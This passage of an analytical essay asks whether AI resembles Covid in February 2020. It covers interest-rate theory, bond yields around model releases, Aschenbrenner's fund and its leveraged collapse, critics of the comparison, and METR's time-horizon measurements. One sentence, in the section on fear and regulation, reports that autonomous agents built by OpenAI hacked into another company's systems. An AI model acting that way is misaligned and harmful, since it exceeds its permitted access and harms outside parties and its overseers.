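Share prices are an awkward test of expectations about AI because they depend on which companies end up with the profits. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) instead look at long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They argue that these rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them very rich or to kill them.

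People who expect to be far richer in thirty years have little reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does now. They would rather borrow and spend some of that future money early. When many people think this way, more want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so interest rates rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains that fear of extinction has the same effect, because people would want to spend their money now and would lend it only at a high rate.

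The standard formula for the real interest rate r is r = ρ + δ + θg, where ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to someone who is getting richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and δ is zero, the real rate is 3% with ordinary growth of 2% a year and 21% with growth of 20% a year.

Few investors are certain of a boom, though, and the rate responds to uncertain prospects in a lopsided way. Suppose there is some chance that growth stays at 2% for ten years and then runs at 20% for twenty. With the same values for ρ and θ, the rate on a thirty-year bond comes out like this:

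| Chance of the boom | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

In the boom, people end up about 67 times richer, so the dollar that the bond pays is worth almost nothing to them. A 20% chance of that cuts the bond's price by about a fifth. Over thirty years, this adds only 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate. A 20% chance of extinction within the thirty years adds about the same. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect a transformed economy, but investors could still give it the one-in-five chance that Shumer thought enough to justify a warning.

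In a blog version of their argument, Chow and colleagues noted that thirty- to fifty-year real interest rates were low. They wrote that this could mean either that markets are good at collecting information and advanced AI is probably decades away, or that investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come. An investor who believes the second explanation can bet on it by shorting long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise.

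Aschenbrenner accepts the theory and takes the second view. He told Patel that there would eventually be a "big bond short", and that he saw a serious chance of real rates above 10% before 2030. He also expected higher rates to lower share prices at that point, because distant profits are worth less today when rates are high. So by his account, share prices might fall if investors correctly foresaw explosive growth.

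Extinction is harder to bet on, because a trader who expects it profits only if other investors come to share the fear while there is still time to spend the money. Investors therefore have little reason to correct a price that understates the danger, so low interest rates are weaker evidence against extinction than against rapid growth.

### What bond yields did when new models came out

Many things affect interest rates, including government borrowing and ageing populations. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried to isolate the effect of AI. They looked at how US bond yields (the rates that bonds pay at their current prices) changed around the release of major models. If a release makes investors expect faster growth or greater danger, the formula implies that long-term yields should rise.

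Yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In an article about releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi put the typical fall in ten-, twenty- and thirty-year yields at more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point). In the worked example above, a change of that size corresponds to a change of about three percentage points in the chance of the boom, which is a lot for a single product launch.

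Andrews and Farboodi first interpreted the falls in yields around AI releases as a loss of belief in transformative AI. In a simple model, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth, or think extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity are less likely. By July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi had extended the study to 30 releases from four companies, between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields still fell, mainly around releases that were good news for the pace of AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast. This makes the first interpretation strange, since investors would have to become less hopeful about AI whenever it did better than expected. The newer version of the paper concludes that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously.

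Other economists had already doubted the gloomy interpretation. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron call the falling yields a puzzle and question whether they mean lower growth expectations. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) separates models that anyone can download from those that stay on a company's servers. It finds that yields moved in opposite directions for the two kinds and that the cumulative effect was smaller.

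The largest problem for the test comes from Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In his earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. In a newer model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero and the extra return investors demand for holding shares climbs from 6% to over 20%. The formula above treats everyone as one average person who gets richer with the economy, whereas Maresca's model has people in different positions. A plausible reason for the result is that people who live on wages expect AI to take their jobs, so they want safe savings even while the economy booms.

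If transformative AI can either raise or lower interest rates, a low rate doesn't show that investors dismiss it. Interest rates are probably still evidence that investors aren't almost all confident of a boom whose gains everyone shares. But they can't show whether investors are making the mistake that Aschenbrenner attributes to them.

### The stock market in late 2026

A simpler problem with applying the comparison to shares is that investors in late 2026 talk about AI constantly and put enormous sums into it. In February 2020, most investors thought the virus would hardly affect American companies.

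Anthropic's listing is the clearest example. *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that the company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and raised about $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, and it had committed roughly $900 billion to computing and infrastructure.

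At that quarter's pace, $900 billion is about thirteen years of revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter for another year, $900 billion would be less than three years of revenue at the new pace. The commitments make sense only to people who expect rapid growth to continue for some time. Investors knew about the commitments when they bought the shares, so although they may be mistaken, they are not judging AI by its present size.

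Aschenbrenner expected this in 2024, when he wrote that by 2025 or 2026 there would be companies worth $10 trillion and "the AI mania will be everywhere". He thought this would make people take AI seriously, much as the stock-market crash had made them take Covid seriously. By his timeline, the stock market has already passed the stage that corresponds to February 2020.

The usual worry in 2026 is that investors are extending the growth curve too far, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks they don't extend it far enough. AI shares fell twice in the second half of the year on fears of a bubble, a period when prices rise well above what future profits can justify. In July, traders grew anxious about huge spending on infrastructure without clear returns. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports another selloff in October, over high valuations and doubts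 that the spending could last.

Both could be right, because investors can overpay for the companies building AI and still not expect AI to change most other businesses. Different expectations should leave different marks on prices:

| What investors expect | Shares in AI companies and their suppliers | Most other shares | Long-term real interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays a modest product | Ordinary | Ordinary | Little change |
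| A boom in AI spending and profits | High | Mixed | Perhaps somewhat higher, as companies borrow to build |
| A transformed economy | High for a few winners | Low, where AI replaces what the companies sell | Much higher in the standard theory, though possibly lower in Maresca's |

Prices in late 2026 look most like the middle row, while Aschenbrenner's latest forecast falls well within the bottom row. In a letter to his investors dated 24 November, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and said that most of today's companies would lose their value on the way, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. 晓静 (2026) reports, in *爆仓的"AI股神"写了一封167页的长信*, that he also expects the leading AI companies' combined yearly revenue to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and thinks more than 400 of the S&P 500 companies could end up with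 limited value.

Investors haven't priced that in, or they would be selling most of the index. But the efficient-market objection is harder to answer for AI than it was for Covid. Few investors in February 2020 had thought hard about how an epidemic spreads. In 2026, many have studied AI companies closely and reached less extreme forecasts than Aschenbrenner's. They may be wrong, but he can no longer attribute their prices to inattention.

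### Being right about AI and losing money

In 2024, Patel asked about investors who were right that the internet would matter but lost money because they bought and sold at the wrong times. Aschenbrenner said that "not blowing up is task number one and two" and that the order of the bets was critical. A few years earlier, for example, AI made up only a couple of percent of business at TSMC, which makes most advanced chips. AI demand could therefore double several times without much effect on TSMC's revenue, though each doubling mattered to the chip designer Nvidia.

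The fund did extremely well for two years. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*, reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. It bought shares in chipmakers, power companies and other firms that would profit from the AI buildout, and shorted industries that might lag behind. Barchart, citing Wall Street Journal figures, reported that by June 2026 the fund managed more than $20 billion and had gained about 270% in the first five months of the year.

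The fund then nearly collapsed. According to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own holds four dollars of shares, so a 25% fall wipes out its capital. In July, several of the fund's main types of holdings fell by about 30%. Its banks demanded more collateral, and it sold shares to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders worked out what it owned and bet that it would have to sell more.

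Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, reported that the fund's short positions in software companies that AI was expected to hurt, such as Adobe, had moved sharply against it at the same time. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, eventually bought most of the fund's publicly traded shares at more than 10% below their market price. The fund lost 67% in the month and survived with about $10 billion, including its stake in Anthropic.

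The latest returns run to the end of September, so they leave out the October selloff. Hedgeweek gives a loss of 65% after fees for the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year so far, which means the fund was up about 440% at the end of June. A client who invested in January had almost doubled their money by the end of September, while one who backed the same view of AI at the end of June had lost nearly two thirds.

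These returns are little help in judging whether AGI is near. AI didn't stop improving in July, so the crash was no evidence against the thesis. The earlier gains were weak evidence for it, since anyone who borrowed heavily to buy AI hardware shares would have made a lot of money, even if they expected only a data-centre boom. Some of the gains may also have been luck. Goldman notes that in early 2025 the fund disclosed about $459 million of options to buy Intel shares, which rose after the US government and Nvidia invested in the company.

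Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, blames the near-collapse on conviction. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) reports his view that investors who feel very sure put too much into a few positions and borrow to add more, which turns bad months into ruin. Confident investors faced unusually little of this risk during Covid because the crash was over in about a month, leaving short sellers little time to run out of money. A bet on AGI may take years to pay off, with several falls of 30% along the way, and any one of them can wipe out a fund that has borrowed enough.

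Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. Under his new rule, which Dina quotes from the letter, the fund accepts volatility but never a risk to its existence, "even if we are totally wrong". He also wrote in the letter that within a year either the fund or the market would turn out to be badly wrong. A copy of the letter circulating online, which 黃 describes as unconfirmed, includes a forecast that Anthropic's annualised revenue could pass $640 billion by the end of 2027. That would require growth of at least 50% a quarter until then. Anthropic grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, and its growth was already slowing.

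## The case that AI is not like a pandemic

Most critics of the February 2020 comparison accept that AI is improving fast, but doubt that the improvement will reach everyone at about the same time, before anyone can adapt, as the virus did. John Coogan, who co-hosts the technology talk show TBPN, published *AI Is Not Covid* the day after Matt Shumer posted his essay. Coogan hated the analogy, though he agreed with Shumer that exponential growth is hard to grasp while it is happening and that many people judge AI by models that are long out of date.

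### S-curves and time to adjust

Coogan first objects that Covid cases had to level off, while AI has far more room to grow. By his rough count, a billion people reported an infection, and that number couldn't grow tenfold again on a planet of eight billion. He measures AI's room to grow in energy, and estimates that humanity uses 13 orders of magnitude less than the Sun's whole output. AI uses less than 1% of the energy people use now, so he adds two more orders of magnitude, for a total of 15, or about fifty doublings.

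On those figures, the ceiling is a reason to worry more about AI than about a virus. That ceiling was also little comfort in February 2020, since 1,000 infections doubling every three days would reach eight billion in 23 doublings, or about ten weeks. Coogan mainly disagrees about how the growth will feel. He expects bottlenecks "all over the place", and so thinks AI will change daily life through a series of S-curves that give people time to adjust.

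How much time people have to adapt depends on how steep each S-curve is. In the logistic model, a technology goes from 10% to 90% of its final level in about 6.3 times its initial doubling time. If the use of AI in some profession starts out doubling every year, the change takes a little over six years, and many people could retrain or retire. If it starts out doubling every three months, the change takes about nineteen months. Coogan's objection depends on how long bottlenecks last, which he doesn't estimate.

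### Uneven exposure

Coogan is more persuasive about who needs the warning. During Covid anyone could fall ill at any time, so it made sense to educate everybody. Coogan imagines telling his friends, a surgeon and a teacher, about AI that writes software. The surgeon might get a better deal on his booking system, but patients will still want him to operate. The teacher's pupils might be more distracted by video feeds, but parents aren't ready to leave their children with a robot. Coogan sees no reason for either friend to change course drastically in February 2026. A commenter on his essay calls AI "reverse COVID", because people with hands-on, face-to-face jobs have the least to worry about.

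Covid also affected people unevenly. It killed old people far more often than young ones, and office workers could work from home while nurses and shop staff could not. Uneven exposure is a reason to give different people different advice, whether about an epidemic or about AI. Shumer had already conceded that the safer kinds of work he recommended, and heavily regulated industries, would "buy time", so he and Coogan mostly disagree about how much time.

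Coogan also considers only the tasks in each friend's own job. A surgeon would notice if many of his patients lost their office jobs and the insurance that came with them. He would notice sooner if someone used AI to attack the hospital's computers.

### A virus spreads unless someone stops it

Pedro Pavón, who teaches AI law, thinks the analogy "falls apart on contact". In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, he argues that Covid was "fast, biological, and indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement, liability rules and inertia before it affects anyone. He also thinks a founder who tests AI tools for a living is among the least representative users, because most workplaces have old computer systems, union contracts and executives who often change their minds.

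"Indifferent" is too strong, since the epidemic slowed when governments restricted travel and contact. But a virus spreads unless someone acts to stop it, whereas a company doesn't use AI until someone there decides to adopt it. The inertia that sped up the epidemic therefore slows AI adoption. Slow institutions lengthen the response lag in step 4 of the argument, but they also delay many of the effects that would require a response.

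This protection covers only the uses that need an institution's consent. A student, a freelancer or a fraudster can start using a new model the day it comes out, and so can the companies that build the models. Competition weakens the protection further, because a law firm that waits may lose clients to one that doesn't.

### AI as normal technology

Ten months before Shumer wrote, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this kind of objection in much more detail in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI is a tool people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades.

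They distinguish four things that people tend to confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread that follows, which may require new laws and reorganised companies. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated these with software: first language models, then an AI code editor, then individuals making simple apps, and eventually extreme personalisation. Shumer's account of his Monday is evidence of early adoption by one enthusiastic user.

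Different things limit the speed of each stage. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practising, but this took more than two decades because companies could not safely let the cars learn from crashes. Tests can also be misleading. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it could partly infer the diagnosis from the treatment. Organisations may take the longest to adapt. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their factories around production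 lines.

None of this requires AI progress to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor complained about readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They wrote that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't change anyone's mind either. Their thesis is about how AI is used, so it is reasonable that high test scores can't refute it. Rapid adoption in work where mistakes have serious consequences would count against it, and their original essay calls the adoption rate of new applications "a key metric to track". They also made two predictions about ability: AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

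The guide also suggests why AI feels like a tsunami. In the 1990s, people got used to the internet at work or at a friend's house while they waited for computers to become affordable. Now a new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and people have to keep deciding whether to use it while others tell them they are falling behind. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling as a bias. They now think instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster but makes it feel dramatically faster. If they are right, Shumer's sense of the ground shaking is weak evidence about how soon other people's work will change.

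### Attackers and self-improving AI

Slow adoption gives little protection against a deliberate attack. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI is abnormally dangerous. They are still optimistic about attacks because they argue that defenders can benefit from AI too. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding security flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became central to defence.

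Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this history was not painless. In the early internet years, 15-year-olds could take down major websites, and today many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI. The normal technology thesis is therefore a much better reply to a warning about office jobs than to one about weapons or cyberattacks.

Another possible exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives soon, treats this as a central disagreement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They answered in the guide that an AI system cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. A better model might find a drug sooner, but the drug would still need clinical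 trials. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

They have since given the possibility more attention. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was such a discontinuity, though he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research non-profit called STABL, whose first agenda item is measuring progress towards self-improvement. The team expects capabilities to keep improving quickly. In its first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

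### Choice, fear and bad law

Chilson and Frazier think Shumer contradicts himself. He writes that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future, and then describes building whole apps from instructions that any reader could type. They give examples of people who use AI for their own purposes, including a father who used Google's Gemini to study his son's life-threatening condition and find the right experts. A virus has no such uses, so comparing AI with one hides what people would lose if AI were held back.

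But the person who directs an AI system is often not the person it affects. A translator can refuse to use AI and still lose clients to it. And people don't always direct these systems. Barrett (2026) recounts in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that autonomous agents OpenAI had created hacked into another company's systems in July 2026.

Chilson and Frazier also object that an essay which opens with a pandemic that killed millions will inevitably frighten people, and that fear of AI is already pushing legislators to clamp down. They would rather see more laws like Montana's, which limits government interference with people's use of AI, and a tax credit for businesses that train their workers. In *Fact checking AI claims*, Nicolle Weeks adds that the analogy makes scepticism feel like "dangerous denial". This is a real weakness, because people say "this seems overblown" before both disasters and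 false alarms, so the reaction doesn't help predict which is coming.

Investors were nervous that month. By Shumer's figure, software shares had lost $1 trillion in a week. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) described traders selling one sector after another, most recently real estate services, for reasons that made little sense to him. Shumer's essay didn't cause the software selloff, which came before it. Evans recommended reading the essay "not to agree, but to see the psychology".

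The objection that fear leads to bad laws doesn't affect whether the comparison is accurate, because a true warning can lead to them too. The objection matters more for choosing a response. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of measures that restrict AI before any harm has occurred, burden the companies instead of the attackers, and bypass normal lawmaking. They recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

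Kapoor and Narayanan instead want resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose, among other things, better screening of synthetic biology orders and security testing for schools and hospitals. Dwarkesh Patel drew a similar lesson from the pandemic when he praised the economists who had planned for vaccines years in advance. Someone can therefore accept the pandemic comparison and still agree with Kapoor and Narayanan about policy.

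### Who gains from urgency

Pavón points out that Shumer runs an AI company whose value rises when AI feels urgent, but adds, "That doesn't make him wrong." Barrett is harsher about Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He calls their apocalyptic talk misdirection because they speak as if they were only witnessing a danger that someone else should prevent. This criticism would be even more serious if the danger were real.

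Leopold Aschenbrenner invested heavily in line with his predictions, which suggests that he believes them. But because he owns shares, he also gains when other investors come to agree with him.

As with Shumer's anecdotes, these interests are a stronger reason to doubt claims that outsiders can't check than to doubt published measurements. They also can't explain every warning. Barrett mentions a former Anthropic employee who said the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030, which is unlikely to help sell them.

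The critics have interests as well. Coogan's newsletter has a long list of sponsors, many of them software companies that would suffer if customers thought AI could replace their products. Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, and Frazier is a senior fellow there. Weeks directs AI communications at the insurer Manulife, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a book coming out in 2027. Hope can distort judgement too. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay may be popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to the same wish.

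### Neglected growth without the disease

Defenders of the comparison can reply that it is about growth that people overlook, not disease. Shumer's "this seems overblown" phase could just as well come before something wonderful.

The reply answers the objection that Covid was biological, and most of the objection about benefits, since people can neglect an opportunity as well as a threat. It also answers Coogan's point about the curve, because there can still be a lot of growth before the curve flattens. It does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that the effects will arrive before people have responded.

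Limiting the analogy to neglected growth also doesn't answer the objection that it relies on fear. The early internet would illustrate neglected growth just as well and frighten fewer people. A pandemic adds speed, harm and a deadline, and the argument from "AI is growing fast" to "act now" depends heavily on them. Without them, the comparison is easier to defend but much less urgent.

### What the sides disagree about

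Several of the remaining disagreements are about facts:

| Question | What the critics expect | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| How long does a new capability take to become routine in work where mistakes are costly? | Years or decades, even if models improve quickly | Less time than workers and governments need to respond |
| Do occupations change one after another or together? | One after another, with screen work first | So many at once that displaced workers have few places to go |
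| Would self-improving AI speed up change outside the laboratory? | Only a little, because trials, laws and habits would still set the pace | A lot, because better AI would shorten those delays too |
| Can a few people do great harm with AI before most organisations use it? | Yes, but good defences can limit the damage | Yes, and before the defences are ready |

Thompson agrees with the critics about jobs but disagrees with them about attacks. Pavón also doubts that AI capability will keep growing exponentially, because data is limited and adding computing power brings diminishing returns.

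## Whether AI progress has a growth rate that can be extrapolated

Pedro Pavón doubts that data and computing power can keep AI on its growth curve, which is an objection to step 1, the claim that AI capability grows exponentially. In February 2020, an epidemiologist could answer such a doubt by explaining why cases doubled. AI forecasters can explain much less about why AI improves, so they rely mostly on one measure of capability that has risen along a fairly steady curve since 2019.

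### Why infections double, and why AI improves

Each infected person passes the virus to a few others, who do the same some days later. The pace depends on how many people they meet, how easily the virus passes between them, and how many of those people are already immune. While these factors stay the same, so does the doubling time, and the virus keeps spreading without any funding.

Each coronavirus infection could cause more infections, but until recently AI progress had no equivalent process. Models improved because companies bought more chips, gathered more data or found better training methods, all of which required funding. When such inputs multiply each other, their growth rates add. If one doubles in time T₁ and another in time T₂, their product doubles in time T, where 1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂.

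Suppose a company's computing power doubles every nine months, and better methods double the output of each chip every twelve. Its effective computing power then doubles every 5.1 months. If computing power instead doubles every eighteen months, the 5.1 months becomes 7.2, even though methods are improving as fast as before. A steady trend in AI therefore requires several separate rates to stay constant, or their changes to offset each other. But a shortage of one input needn't stop the growth, whereas an epidemic has no substitute for people to infect.

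AI capability is also harder to measure than infection. Health services missed most infections in early 2020, but there was a true number to estimate. Measuring AI capability requires someone to choose a scale first, and that choice can determine whether the curve looks exponential.

If a model fails a task whenever any step goes wrong, 99% accuracy per step gives it an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps, and at 99.75%, about 277. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task the model can manage, while accuracy rises by smaller amounts as it nears 100%. The claim that "AI is growing exponentially" is therefore true of this model's task length but not of its accuracy.

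### How METR turns test results into hours

Most claims that AI progress is exponential rely on the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task several times.

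METR next fits a curve to each model's results. The chance that the model completes a task of length t is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the 50% horizon was about twelve hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

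A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who knew the code would be quicker.

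METR's method at least does not assume that time horizons grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a model's horizon is estimated without using its release date. METR plots the horizons against time only afterwards, so the points could have fallen on any curve.

### Doubling times in 2025 and 2026

METR's first paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time have mostly been shorter. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, split the record by year and found faster growth in 2025 than in 2024. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, and its new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old error ranges (METR, 2026). *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical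 reanalysis, used the enlarged set. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's idea to a different collection of tasks.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

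| Estimate | Models or period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first paper | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months | 5.7 times |
| The statistical reanalysis | METR's enlarged task set | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
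| METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | Latest models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Epidemiologists would be puzzled if an epidemic's doubling time halved over two years without a change in the virus or in people's behaviour. Something evidently changed in AI too, so the seven-month doubling time was not fixed, and anyone who extrapolated it from 2025 would have underestimated later progress.

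The November update also includes results that a doubling time can't describe. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model intensively on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. They can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

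### How wrong the numbers could be

The horizon estimate for any single model is very uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example from 2025, when METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. The post objects to drawing large conclusions about AGI from "just 14 samples".

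A research note from METR (2026) lists many more problems. In March 2026 the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the error range for a model was often a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6 it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published, which a model might have seen in training, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from twelve hours to seven. (Anthropic said it had not trained on them.)

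The choice of curve also affects the estimate, sometimes counterintuitively. If METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon would fall from twelve hours to nine. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

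The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. As with undercounted infections in 2020, an error by a constant factor doesn't affect the estimated growth rate.

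An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would most affect the newest models, which complete the longest tasks. METR's best guess, a very tentative one, was that correcting for noise in the human completion times would cut the leading models' time horizons by about 30%. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size puts the curve about two months too far ahead, which a forecaster can tolerate.

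Nguyen and Fithian point out that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. In METR's data, thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Still, the dates suggest that the apparent growth did not come from this easy stretch of the scale. The horizon doubled every six months between GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes, February 2025). Over the following year, on the harder stretch, it doubled every three to four months, depending on which figure for Opus 4.6 one uses.

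The measured time horizon depends on the tasks. On the WeirdML tasks, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but the doubling time was similar. METR has also found exponential growth in several other fields, with very different horizons.

AI progress looks much less impressive in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's scale at an 80% success rate with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. He estimated that METR's scale implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models at the start of September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

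Some of that gap probably comes from the method. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from another index because METR had not yet measured those models. An 80% threshold is also hard to meet on real requests, because if a fifth of them are unclear or impossible, no model can reach it at any task length. The data also cover only four months at one company. Still, these problems probably don't explain all of a 133-fold gap. Step 1 is well supported for self-contained tasks with checkable answers, but the growth rate is largely unknown for the messier work that makes up most jobs.

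### The Wharton curve

The best-known attempt to show that growth in AI capabilities is already slowing is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The fit put the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025, eight months before the date on the preprint.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the two curves were fitted differently. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, so a ten-minute miss on a recent model counts heavily and GPT-2, whose horizon is tiny, hardly counts. METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same in 2019 as in 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

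An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes near it levels off at four and a half hours or less. METR had listed Claude Opus 4.5 on its public page with a horizon of about five hours on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the model is not among the preprint's 15. For the later Opus 4.6, even the low end of the error range was above the ceiling. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the Washington think tank FAI, recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the preprint appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time".

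Ge and colleagues also had a more careful model, which treats capability as the product of two S-curves. One is for the underlying language model and the other is for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem at length before answering, which companies began training for directly in 2024. The first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. Extending GPT-5's horizon along METR's trend gives roughly seven hours for July. Opus 4.6's central estimate had passed seven hours in February, and by November the leading models had horizons of about a working week.

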